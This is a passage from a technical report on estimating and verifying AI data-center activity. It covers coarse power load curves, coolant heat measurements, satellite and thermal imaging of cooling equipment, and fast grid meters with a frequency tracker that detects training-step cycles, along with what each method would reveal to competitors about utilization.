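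If all 466 stops had lasted ten minutes and come at random times, they would have lowered about 15 percent of the 5,184 readings in that period. A competitor with the readings could have counted most of the stops, though those close together would have merged. The number and length of the stops would have shown how often the cluster failed and how quickly it recovered. Both depend on engineering that a competitor might want to compare with its own. Meta worked to shorten startup and save the model's state faster, and it built tools to find faults quickly.

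Power readings taken every fifteen minutes would not have shown what caused the interruptions. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but a faulty GPU and a software bug can produce the same dip in power. Regular maintenance might stand out in the readings if it always came at the same hour.

The curve also doesn't show the time lost to repeated work. After a restart, the run continues from the last saved copy of the model and repeats any work done after that save, with the chips drawing their normal power. In the ten-minute example, the stops add up to 78 hours, or 6 percent of the period, and repeated work could take up to another 4 percent.

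Uptime still matters for estimating utilization. A competitor could not tell from total chip-hours how much of the gap between Llama's overall 35 percent and the 41 percent measured during training came from stops. A load curve would largely show this, and the competitor could then use the declared number of operations to estimate utilization during training more accurately.

### Busy chips and efficient chips

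Latif and colleagues' experiments on the eight-GPU server suggest that the height of the curve mostly shows how busy the chips are, not how well the operator uses them. The team ran two kinds of training and two stress tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and measured the server's power at the rack's distribution units rather than inside the chips.

| Workload | Median power | Duration | Energy | GPU utilization |
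| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 1.86 kW | – | – | – |
| Image classifier, batches of 512 | 4.68 kW | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh | 36% |
| Image classifier, batches of 4,096 | 6.26 kW | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh | 77% |
| Language model with 13 billion weights | 7.92 kW | 8 hours | 62 kWh | 93% |
| GPU stress test | 7.97 kW | 1 hour | 8 kWh | 100% |

GPU utilization here is a measure of busyness, not MFU.

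In both runs, the image classifier went through the same 50,000 small pictures 200 times. With larger batches, it used about 11 joules per picture instead of 44 and processed pictures five times as fast, yet the server's power rose by only 34 percent. Someone who saw only the two power levels could tell that the larger batches kept the chips busier, but would greatly underestimate the gain in efficiency. Idle power explains part of this. The server uses 1.86 kilowatts even when it does no work, and the slower run drew that power for 27 hours instead of 5.

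The fourfold figure needs some caution. The pictures were only 32 pixels wide, so small batches probably left the GPUs short of work, which would not happen with a large language model. Larger batches can also make each pass through the data less useful, because the model updates its weights less often. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model with 70 billion weights, they went from 2 servers to 16 and the batch grew eightfold. The model then needed 2.64 passes through its data instead of 0.91, and the total energy went up.

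The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem with estimating efficiency from power readings. Training the language model drew 7.92 kilowatts, and the stress test drew almost the same, 7.97. The stress test multiplies matrices continuously but produces no useful output, so its MFU is zero.

This can happen because the chips use energy for every operation they perform, useful or not. They also use energy to move data, which can account for much of their power when they do little arithmetic. For inference, Wilkins and colleagues report that a GPU draws 80 to 90 percent of its rated power during prefill, when arithmetic limits its speed. It still draws 40 to 60 percent during decode, when memory limits its speed. Training configurations can also draw similar power at different speeds.

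Low power readings are more informative than high ones. A site near its idle power cannot be training at scale, and one that stays at half its usual level for a week has probably left many chips unused. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* predicts a server's average power from the number of operations it performs, with an average error of 11.4 percent. It assumes that every component eventually reaches a maximum power. If a competitor uses such a model in reverse to estimate operations from power, a small error in power will produce a large error in operations when the server is near its maximum.

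An outsider also has to know how much power a server draws when fully busy. The highest draw that Latif and colleagues recorded in training was 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* puts the average for demanding training at no more than 76 percent of the rating, and finds errors of 27 to 37 percent in estimates that assume the rated power. Dividing the 16.2 megawatts in the earlier example by 10.2 kilowatts gives about 1,590 servers instead of 2,048. Someone who expected busy servers to draw their rated power might also see a site at 78 percent of that level and wrongly conclude that a fifth of the chips were idle.

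### Several jobs behind one meter

So far, this section has assumed that a single run uses the whole site. Many data centers run hundreds or thousands of smaller jobs at once, and their meters record only the combined power use.

To study how such a sum forms, Vercellino and colleagues measured the power draw of processors and GPUs every 0.1 seconds on servers with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. The servers fine-tuned a language model, trained an image generator, and ran inference with another language model. The researchers then used these measurements to simulate the load curve of a whole data center over a year in one-minute steps, with job patterns taken from real computing centers.

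The recordings are detailed. When fine-tuning began, power rose for about three minutes while the software loaded the model, then fluctuated quickly as computing alternated with communication. On 16 servers, the image generator's power draw swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The simulated data center had 2,840 servers and a rated computing load of 10 megawatts. With 60 percent of the servers occupied, the image generator's 36-kilowatt swing was less than 1 percent of the average load, and users submitted 7,590 jobs a day, or about 79 every fifteen minutes. Nobody could pick out the start or end of one such job from the total.

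Daily and weekly patterns were still visible. Load tended to rise after 8 a.m. and peak after 4 p.m., and some evenings were regularly busier than others. The patterns were clearest when the site was moderately busy. At 20 percent occupancy, idle servers' power dominated the curve, and at 80 percent the load often stayed at its maximum because jobs were queued.

The share of occupied servers survived too. Vercellino and colleagues give the average load at four levels of occupancy, and the results lie almost on a straight line:

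average load ≈ 1.2 MW + 5.9 MW × share of servers occupied

The 1.2 megawatts is the idle power of all 2,840 servers. An outsider could use this relationship to estimate occupancy from the average load to within about a percentage point. The estimate would be less certain at a real site, because the 5.9 megawatts depends on the kinds of jobs, and the simulation used only two kinds. Occupancy also has little to do with efficiency. Even with every server in use, the simulated load never went above about 73 percent of the rated power, because none of the recorded jobs kept its servers near their maximum.

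Sharp changes in power at individual servers also mostly canceled out when Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site that serves users, using 240 servers and request patterns from a Microsoft service. Relative variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) fell from 0.583 for one server to 0.127 for the site. If the servers had varied independently, it would have fallen to about 0.04. Much of the remaining variation is probably the daily rhythm that all the servers share, which is the main pattern visible at fifteen-minute resolution.

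The daily rhythm in power use has some commercial value. If the chips and the model stay the same, a rising afternoon peak suggests growing demand, and an outsider could track it from month to month. A peak that flattens out could mean the site has run out of capacity. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulation of an inference site, the load leveled off at 80 percent of rated power when all servers were busy, and at the highest demand they tested, the site could not serve about 15 percent of requests in time. But an outsider could not tell from the curve how many requests each server handled, because power levels off as the request rate rises.

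The power swings of one very large training run don't smooth out in the same way, because its chips start, pause and stop together. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements from commercial clouds in which simultaneous peaks in power use left training clusters with only about 3 percent spare power, compared with about 21 percent for inference. Other work at the site makes the dips in total power smaller but doesn't remove them. If the remaining 7,600 or so GPUs in Meta's cluster had drawn steady training power, a ten-minute stop in the run would have lowered the total by 17 to 35 percent instead of 25 to 51 percent.

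When several runs of similar size share a meter, a dip in power shows that one of them stopped but not which one. New jobs may also fill the freed servers within minutes, in which case the total barely changes when a run ends. Separate meters for each hall or tenant would remove much of this ambiguity, so how much a fifteen-minute interval protects an operator depends on what else shares its meter.

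## Cooling data and infrared images

A verifier can also use a site's cooling system to measure how much power the computers use, since nearly all of that power leaves the building as heat. In many new AI data centers, water or another liquid carries most of that heat. The liquid absorbs heat as it flows through metal plates on the chips, then passes it to a second loop that leads to chillers or cooling towers outside. The engineering society ASME describes liquid cooling as a mainstream requirement now that AI has raised power loads.

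### From water to watts

To calculate the heat a loop carries away, a verifier needs a flow meter and two thermometers, one where the water enters and one where it leaves:

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree Celsius, about 4,190 joules for water. If the water at a 100-megawatt site warms by 10 degrees, the flow must be

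100,000,000 / (4,190 × 10) ≈ 2,400 kilograms per second

or about 2.4 cubic meters. An error of half a degree in the temperature rise would change the calculated heat by 5 percent, or 5 megawatts.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) applies this formula to sensor data from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with about 38,000 AMD GPUs. It finds that the water removes about 94.5 percent of the power consumed. The rest presumably leaves through the air. Frontier averaged 16.9 megawatts over 183 days, and its main loop carries 5,000 to 6,000 gallons a minute, so the water should warm by 10 to 12 degrees. That fits the temperatures in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), which are 18 to 25 degrees for water going in and 25 to 40 for water coming out.

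The same formula works for air, but the flow is much harder to measure. Removing 100 megawatts of heat with a 10-degree rise would take about 8,300 cubic meters of air per second, spread over many fans and vents. Air temperature alone would show little beyond whether the servers were on.

Water use is an even less direct measure. Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules. If evaporation removed all the heat from a 100-megawatt site, the site would use about 3.6 million liters a day. The share of heat actually removed this way depends on the weather and the design of the cooling plant, and a site with dry coolers uses almost no water for cooling.

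### Why heat lags behind power

When chips start drawing more power, the metal and water around them have to warm up before the full heat reaches the thermometer. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a liquid-cooled rack as a single mass with one temperature. Without the small loss to the room's air, its equation is

C × dT/dt = Q − k × (T − T_in)

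where Q is the heat from the chips, T the rack's temperature, T_in the temperature of the incoming coolant, C the energy that warms the rack by one degree, and k the heat the coolant removes per second for each degree of difference. After a sudden change in power, the temperature completes 63 percent of its own change in C / k seconds, which is the time constant. Engineers call this behavior a first-order lag.

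If the time constant were 60 seconds, C for a 100-kilowatt rack with a 10-degree rise would be 600 kilojoules per degree, the same as about 1.5 tonnes of copper. Dense AI racks weigh more than a tonne, so a 60-second time constant is plausible, although parts of the rack may barely warm up.

If power rises and falls smoothly, the fraction of the swing that survives in the temperature is

1 / √(1 + (2π × time constant / length of cycle)²)

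| Length of the power cycle | Share that survives, 60-second time constant | Share that survives, 120-second time constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0.27% (about 1/380) | 0.13% |
| 1 minute | 16% | 8% |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 99% | 98% |

With a 60-second time constant, a training step that lowers power by 30 percent once a second would change the water temperature by less than a hundredth of a degree. Frontier's cooling sensors also report too slowly to capture that cycle, the fastest every 15 seconds and others every ten minutes. Coolant readings are therefore unlikely to reveal the step rate. Electricity readings are smoothed much less, because the power supply responds quickly. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) found that a power supply's input current lagged behind the GPU by only tens of milliseconds. A 30-millisecond lag would preserve 98 percent of a one-second cycle's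 amplitude.

Measured time constants for cooling systems are hard to find. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 seconds for air handling and 120 seconds for chillers, after a 90-second delay while the heat travels. These values come from earlier literature and describe the cooling equipment's electricity use, not the coolant's temperature. The team has not yet tested them against metered cooling power. ASHRAE, the cooling engineers' society, has asked for research into the time constants of liquid-cooling failures, which suggests that good data are scarce there too.

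The cooling system's controls can also affect the readings. In a simulation from *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), the fans briefly overcooled the water after each sudden change in computing load, and the supply temperature took up to seven minutes to settle. At Frontier, valves adjust the flow to hold a set temperature, so a verifier who measured only temperature could miss much of a change in heat.

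Frequent coolant temperature readings can reveal more than fifteen-minute power averages. Large training runs regularly pause to save a copy of the model. Chaudhary and colleagues assume pauses of 30 seconds to three minutes, roughly every ten to twenty minutes, with power at 40 percent of its usual level. A 30-second pause would lower a fifteen-minute power average by about 2 percent, which is easy to miss. If the coolant flow is constant and its temperature responds with a 60-second time constant, the same pause would lower a 10-degree rise in coolant temperature by 2.4 degrees. A competitor with these readings might therefore learn how often an operator saves its model and how long each save takes. The dips would be smaller if the software saved copies in the background or if other jobs shared the cooling loop.

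### Checking the meter and estimating PUE

Heat readings let a verifier check an electricity meter with different instruments. The two readings won't match exactly, but the gap should stay fairly stable. If it is usually 5 or 6 percent, as at Frontier, and then grows to 20 percent, either an instrument has failed or electricity is going somewhere the verifier doesn't know about.

A verifier can also combine the electricity and cooling readings to estimate PUE. Suppose a site draws 120 megawatts and cooling water carries 94.5 megawatts of heat away from its computers. If the verifier knows that the water removes 94.5 percent of their heat, then the computers use 100 megawatts and the PUE is 1.2. Assuming that the water removes all the heat would give a PUE of 1.27. That error is much smaller than the error from assuming 1.5 instead of 1.2, as in the Llama example. Coolant sensors therefore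 remove some of the uncertainty about an operator's efficiency.

It may be possible to estimate PUE without metering the cooling equipment. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* describes a simulation of Frontier's pumps, towers and controls whose only inputs were the heat from the computers and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which reflects both heat and humidity. Over about 24 hours, its PUE stayed within 1.4 percent of the value from sensor data. Because Frontier's PUE is only 1.03 to 1.10, an error of that size is large relative to the overhead. At a PUE of 1.05, it is nearly a third of the overhead. Building the simulation also took detailed knowledge of the plant, which a competitor would probably lack.

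### Cooling design as a clue to the chips

An NVIDIA NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs, uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a typical rack in a non-AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Pipes that bring liquid to every rack are therefore a fairly good sign of dense equipment, but they are much less useful for identifying the chips inside. Frontier, for example, is also liquid-cooled, but it uses older AMD chips, mostly for scientific work.

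One cooling plant can also serve several generations of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska uses four types of Google's own AI chip, the TPU (v5e, v5p, v6e and v7). Epoch studies the cooling equipment closely, but when it lacks direct information about the chips, it infers their type from who owns them and when the site opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site operating by mid-2025 uses NVIDIA B200s.

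A wrong guess about the chips matters a great deal. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha with its estimates for a site in Memphis, from *Colossus 2*, and a site in Inner Mongolia, from *Huawei Horinger*. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Estimated chips |
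| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | NVIDIA B200, B300 |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | Four types of TPU |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 | Ascend 910B, 910C |

On these figures, Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger does. An outsider estimating a site's computing from its cooling capacity alone would have to allow for a difference that large.

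### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Fans and cooling towers are large enough to count from space, so outsiders can estimate a site's capacity without any sensors inside it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how. Analysts identify the type of equipment in ordinary satellite images, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these features into cooling capacity. Then

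IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where the overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the whole site's power, Epoch multiplies IT power by a peak PUE, usually 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion. That conversion assumes the water warms by about 5.6°C. The close match confirms the equipment's rated capacity, but not how much heat the building produces.

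Where Epoch AI had a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its cooling model gave between 77 and 118 percent of that value. Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this is not an independent test. Overall, Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

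The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had contributed to Epoch AI's project, gives Epoch's range for xAI's first Colossus site as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure is 300. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources, including cooling equipment, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. Epoch's worst error was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

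Even a rough estimate is useful for checking a company's claims. After Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, an Epoch image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The 946 megawatts in the table is a later, August 2026 estimate that also draws on company disclosures and drone images.

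Estimates like these cover much of the industry. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Competitors can therefore learn the approximate size of many sites whether or not a verifier installs a meter.

Cooling data and infrared images provide little information about hardware efficiency. If a power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, utilization calculated from it could come out anywhere from 25 to 49 percent when the true figure is 35 percent. Cooling equipment also indicates only how much heat a site could remove, and operators may leave part of that capacity unused.

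Small sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, where cooling towers look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1 megawatt, a data center may have the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100 kilowatts, it fits in a shipping container. In the one test they cite, an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Some large buildings are also difficult. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard halls can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside.

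### Heat seen from above

Ordinary images show construction better than daily operation, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, but they occasionally show signs of activity. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* identifies colored smears on some cooling-tower fans in an August 2026 image of Horinger. Motion caused the smears, so at least some of the equipment was running.

Thermal images could show this more directly. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution satellite image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the heat from chillers and transformers shows which parts of the site were active. The company gives no estimate of power use in megawatts. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image probably dates from 2023, before the satellite failed. A replacement, HotSat-2,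 was working by May 2026, when SatVu released images of energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*.

Free thermal data are much less suitable. Landsat 9 returns to the same place every 16 days, while the MODIS instrument passes daily but has pixels 250 to 1,000 meters wide, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025). Spread over a 1,000-meter pixel, 100 megawatts of heat is 100 watts per square meter, about a tenth of strong midday sunlight. Landsat would pass over a site three or four times during a 54-day training run, which is too few to date the run's start or end precisely.

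Clouds would spoil the readings from some of those satellite passes. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (Alfouly, 2026) explains that a thermal sensor above a cloud measures the cloud top instead of the ground, and that thin cloud makes the ground look cooler than it is. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which is hard to reconcile with these effects. A thermal camera beside the cooling equipment would avoid the clouds, but wind, rain and sunlight could still change the surface temperatures it measures.

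If one cooling plant serves several buildings or tenants, its towers release their combined heat, and neither a satellite nor a sensor on the main pipe can measure each one's share. Sensors closer to the racks can measure the shares separately. Frontier has 25 coolant distribution units, the heat exchangers between the racks and the main loop, and each serves about three racks. Readings from every unit would show which groups of racks were busy, so an operator that wanted to reveal only its total power would have reason to prefer a sensor on the main pipe.

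Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging promising for finding hidden data centers, but they acknowledge that remote sensing may also miss sites that are underground or release their heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking AI chips through the supply chain to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings. At a site the operator has declared, a verifier can put sensors on the cooling pipes instead of relying on images of the roof.

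## A facility meter that samples several times a second

A power meter that takes several readings a second can show individual training steps, which fifteen-minute averages and coolant temperatures smooth away. Kimpson and colleagues test whether a verifier could use the rise and fall of power within each step to detect a large undeclared training run. The same readings would give a rival the step rate, which depends partly on how efficiently the operator trains.

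### A simulated data center

Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real facility with many GPUs, so they tested their detector on simulated ones. They took the training part of the simulation from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who wanted to know whether AI data centers could make a whole power grid oscillate. In this model, the length of a step is

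T = 1 / (f × (1 + ξ))

where f is the run's usual step rate and ξ is a random variation of about 10 percent, different for every step. The simulation picks an f between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz for each run. With computation filling 55 to 80 percent of each step and power 30 percent lower on average during the exchange, a run with one-second steps might draw full power for 0.7 seconds and 70 percent of it for the other 0.3.

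Ko and Zhu based the range of step rates on grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz. They took the share of time spent on computation from studies of GPU activity, and the 30 percent drop from research on language models in the cloud. They could compare the simulated power only qualitatively with public recordings. The shapes were similar but the dominant frequencies differed, which they attributed to different GPUs and model sizes. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta also told them that the behavior matched their experience. This evidence supports the shape of the cycle reasonably well, but its speed and depth less well.

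The power swings could be much deeper than 30 percent. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA report power readings from a large production run in which GPUs draw close to their rated power while calculating and can fall close to idle power while exchanging data. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing for 100,000 H100s at 66.7 megawatts, or 600 watts per GPU plus losses in the power supply. A 30 percent drop from 700 watts per GPU, with the same losses, would produce a swing of only 23 megawatts. Deeper swings should make training easier to detect.

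Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the step rate because real runs speed up and slow down. In their simulated data center, one large training run uses 90 percent of the AI power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. They also simulated the same site with inference in place of the large run. The detector has to use five minutes of readings to distinguish the two cases.

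### Following a line that drifts

A power cycle that repeats once a second shows up in a frequency spectrum as a narrow peak, or line, at 1 hertz. If the step rate drifts while the verifier is watching, the peak spreads over neighboring frequencies, and a test that looks for one sharp peak may miss it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, where signals also drift. It works as follows:

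1. Subtract the average power from the five minutes of readings, then cut them into 16-second frames that start 8 seconds apart. This gives 36 overlapping frames.
2. Calculate each frame's spectrum and keep the 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, which are 0.0625 hertz apart.
3. Divide the strength of each frequency by the median for its frame and take the natural logarithm. A frequency twice as strong as the median gets a score of 0.69. Because each frame has its own median, a general rise in the site's power doesn't look like a line.
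4. Pick one frequency in every frame so that the total score is as high as possible, but subtract 1 point for every 0.0625 hertz of movement from one frame to the next.
5. Divide the total by 36 and report training if the result is above a threshold of about 0.91. Only 1 percent of the simulated sites without a large training run score higher than that.

The penalty in the fourth step separates training from inference. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but different ones in each frame, so a path that jumps between them loses many points. A training line moves slowly, so a path can follow it and lose only a few. The tracker is named after the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all. For each frequency in a frame, the algorithm keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those 23 paths into the next frame.

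The team tested the tracker on 200 simulated training runs at each of six levels of drift. It detected every run when the step rate typically drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, 99 percent at 0.8 hertz and 96 percent at 1.5 hertz. A conventional test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs when there was no drift, but 59 percent at 0.1 hertz of drift and 23 percent at 0.4 hertz.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a verifier who judged each of a day's 288 five-minute windows separately would get about three false alarms a day at a site that was following the rules. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the windows into one test over a whole day, which gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. An operator could try to disguise the cycle, but in these simulations the most effective disguises made training much more expensive.

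The false-alarm rates depend on the simulated inference, which the team has not checked against measured power. If real inference is more regular than the simulated inference, a threshold of 0.91 would produce more false alarms. A verifier could instead set the threshold from readings taken at the site when nobody was training there.

### How fast the meter has to be

In the simulations, the tracker works well if the meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection falls to 33 percent if the meter takes only one reading a second, and to 32 percent if it takes twenty a second but averages each over a full second.

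The effect of averaging follows from a simple formula. If power rises and falls smoothly f times a second and the meter averages over τ seconds, the share of the swing that survives is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When the window is exactly as long as one cycle, every reading contains a full high phase and a full low phase, so all the readings are the same and the formula gives zero.

| Step time | Step rate | 0.1-second window | 0.5-second window | 1-second window | 2-second window |
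| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67 s | 1.5 Hz | 96% | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| 1 s | 1 Hz | 98% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 s | 0.5 Hz | 100% | 90% | 64% | 0% |
| 2.5 s | 0.4 Hz | 100% | 94% | 76% | 23% |
| 6.1 s | 0.16 Hz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 83% |

A one-second window therefore shrinks the line of any run with a step rate close to 1 hertz, the middle of the simulated range, so much that it no longer stands out from the slower fluctuations that remain. The tracker still finds some runs near 0.5 hertz, because the window preserves 64 percent of their swing. With a fifteen-minute window, at most 0.2 percent of the swing would remain, even if each step took six seconds.

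Taking readings too rarely causes a different problem, called aliasing. If power cycles 0.9 times a second and the meter takes a brief reading once a second, each reading falls earlier in the cycle than the last, and the readings appear to cycle at 0.1 hertz. Any step rate between 0.7 and 1.3 hertz appears below 0.3 hertz, outside the tracker's search range. Only 40 percent of the simulated range remains detectable, which roughly explains why detection falls to a third.

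A meter that takes two readings a second shows a step rate of 1.5 hertz as 0.5 hertz, an error called aliasing. The tracker can still find the signal, but at the wrong frequency. A rival who wanted the true step rate would need a faster meter. A verifier would also need a faster one if their meter filters out rapid changes before taking a reading, as many do to avoid aliasing. Kimpson and colleagues put the minimum for such a meter at about 3.4 readings a second.

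If the equipment between the chips and the meter removed at least 90 percent of the power swing at frequencies around 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, detection would fall to between 45 and 63 percent. Batteries and power smoothing could also weaken the signal.

Some utilities already have meters that are fast enough. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current on the grid, typically take 30 readings a second. Ordinary grid telemetry is much slower. *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis* (Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues, 2026) uses readings that the Virginia utility Dominion Energy collects about every four seconds. NASPI (2026), an industry group for phasor units, notes that the slower oscillations from training steps usually fall between 0.1 and 1 hertz, and that utilities have widely deployed the units to detect grid oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 hertz. A verifier might therefore be able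 to use an instrument already on the grid, and a utility with a phasor unit near a large training site may already have a record of the site's step rate.

### A training load recorded in Virginia

Dominion has such a record. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes unexpected power swings at a substation that serves a data center. Engineers noticed the swings after an outage on a nearby line. The grid at first seemed to have a stability problem, but longer records showed that the data center's own load was cycling. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) gives the rate as about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, from a year-long record.

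A later paper, *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026), identifies the site as a 100-megawatt AI training load. The site's power spectrum has lines at 0.4 and 0.8 hertz. The 0.8-hertz line is probably a harmonic, a weaker line at a multiple of the main frequency that appears when power rises and falls abruptly instead of smoothly. Both lines disappeared on a single day in July.

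These readings confirm that a training cycle can still be detected on the grid after passing through a data center's power equipment, which the simulation had to assume. They don't test the tracker, and no published study seems to have tested it on readings from a real facility. They also don't show how typical the simulated step rates are. The Virginia line, at 0.4 hertz, is within the band the tracker searches but below the step rate of every large training run in the simulation.

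Other loads with a regular cycle can set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training, including a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. They also tried three more elaborate classifiers, and each labeled each of the five loads as training in at least 97 percent of cases. Real inference may sometimes look similar, for example when an operator runs a finished model over a large collection of documents in equal batches.

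The chips' own power management can also produce a line. On a single A100, the team measured one between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz whenever the load varied. Training is still the more likely explanation for the Virginia line, which is in the same range, because power controllers on separate GPUs don't switch in unison and their fluctuations partly cancel out. Across 10,000 GPUs, the combined swing would be about 100 times that of one GPU for the controllers and 10,000 times for synchronized training.

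### From step rate to utilization

A rival would be less interested in whether a known site is training than in how well it does so. The connection between step rate and MFU comes from calculating the work in one step in two ways. By the usual rule, a step takes six operations per parameter (weight) for every token in the batch. The chips perform their peak rate times the MFU in operations per second, so

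step time = 6 × parameters × tokens per batch / (chips × peak rate × MFU)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives enough detail to calculate this for Llama 3 405B. In its 16,384-GPU configuration, 128 groups of GPUs each process 16 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, which makes a batch of 16.8 million tokens. With the reported MFU of 41 percent,

6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million / (16,384 × 989 trillion × 0.41) ≈ 6.1 seconds

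or 0.16 hertz. If Meta's MFU figure also includes the attention operations that the rule of six leaves out, the step would take about 6.7 seconds instead. On 8,192 GPUs, where Meta reports 430 trillion operations per second for each chip, a step would take 11.6 seconds, or 0.09 hertz.

All these rates are below 0.3 hertz, the lowest frequency the tracker searches, so its detection rate of at least 96 percent doesn't apply to a run like this one. The tracker might still detect the run through harmonics, since a run at 0.16 hertz with abrupt power changes would also produce lines near 0.33 and 0.49 hertz. In an idealized cycle with two power levels, the line near 0.33 hertz has 16 percent of the main line's amplitude if computation fills 55 percent of the step, and 81 percent if computation fills 80 percent. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test runs this slow.

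They note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame covers 16 cycles at 1 hertz but only about two and a half of Llama's steps. To cover 16 steps, a frame would have to last 98 seconds, and five minutes of readings would provide only five overlapping frames. This should not be a serious obstacle for a run that lasts weeks, because the verifier can watch for much longer. But the team would have to measure the false-alarm rate again, since cooling and other equipment may also cycle at these lower frequencies.

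Runs with slow steps can also be measured with a slower meter. Averaging over one second hides the steps of a run at 1 hertz but preserves 96 percent of the main swing of a run at 0.16 hertz. For runs like Llama 3, a verifier could probably use a slower meter than the simulations suggest, and an operator could not rely on one-second averages to hide the run's step rate.

Typical step rates today are uncertain. Choukse and colleagues report power swings that repeat every second or less to every few tens of seconds, depending on job size. In their production recording, most of the spectral energy was between 0.2 and 3 hertz.

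To find the MFU from the step time, a rival would rearrange the equation:

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per batch / (chips × peak rate × step time)

The meter gives only the step time. Meta published the other figures for Llama 3, but a rival would usually have to guess some of them, and any error in a guess causes a proportional error in the result. The table shows what a rival who measured 6.1 seconds would calculate with one wrong guess.

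| Wrong guess | Calculated MFU |
| --- | --- |
| None | 41% |
| 300 billion parameters instead of 405 billion | 30% |
| 24,000 GPUs instead of 16,384 | 28% |
| A batch of 8.4 million tokens instead of 16.8 million | 20.5% |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 20.5% |

At the Virginia site, a 2.5-second step fits both a model with 400 billion parameters and a batch of 30 million tokens and a model with 1.2 trillion parameters and a batch of 10 million. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, a rival would also have to know how many it uses.

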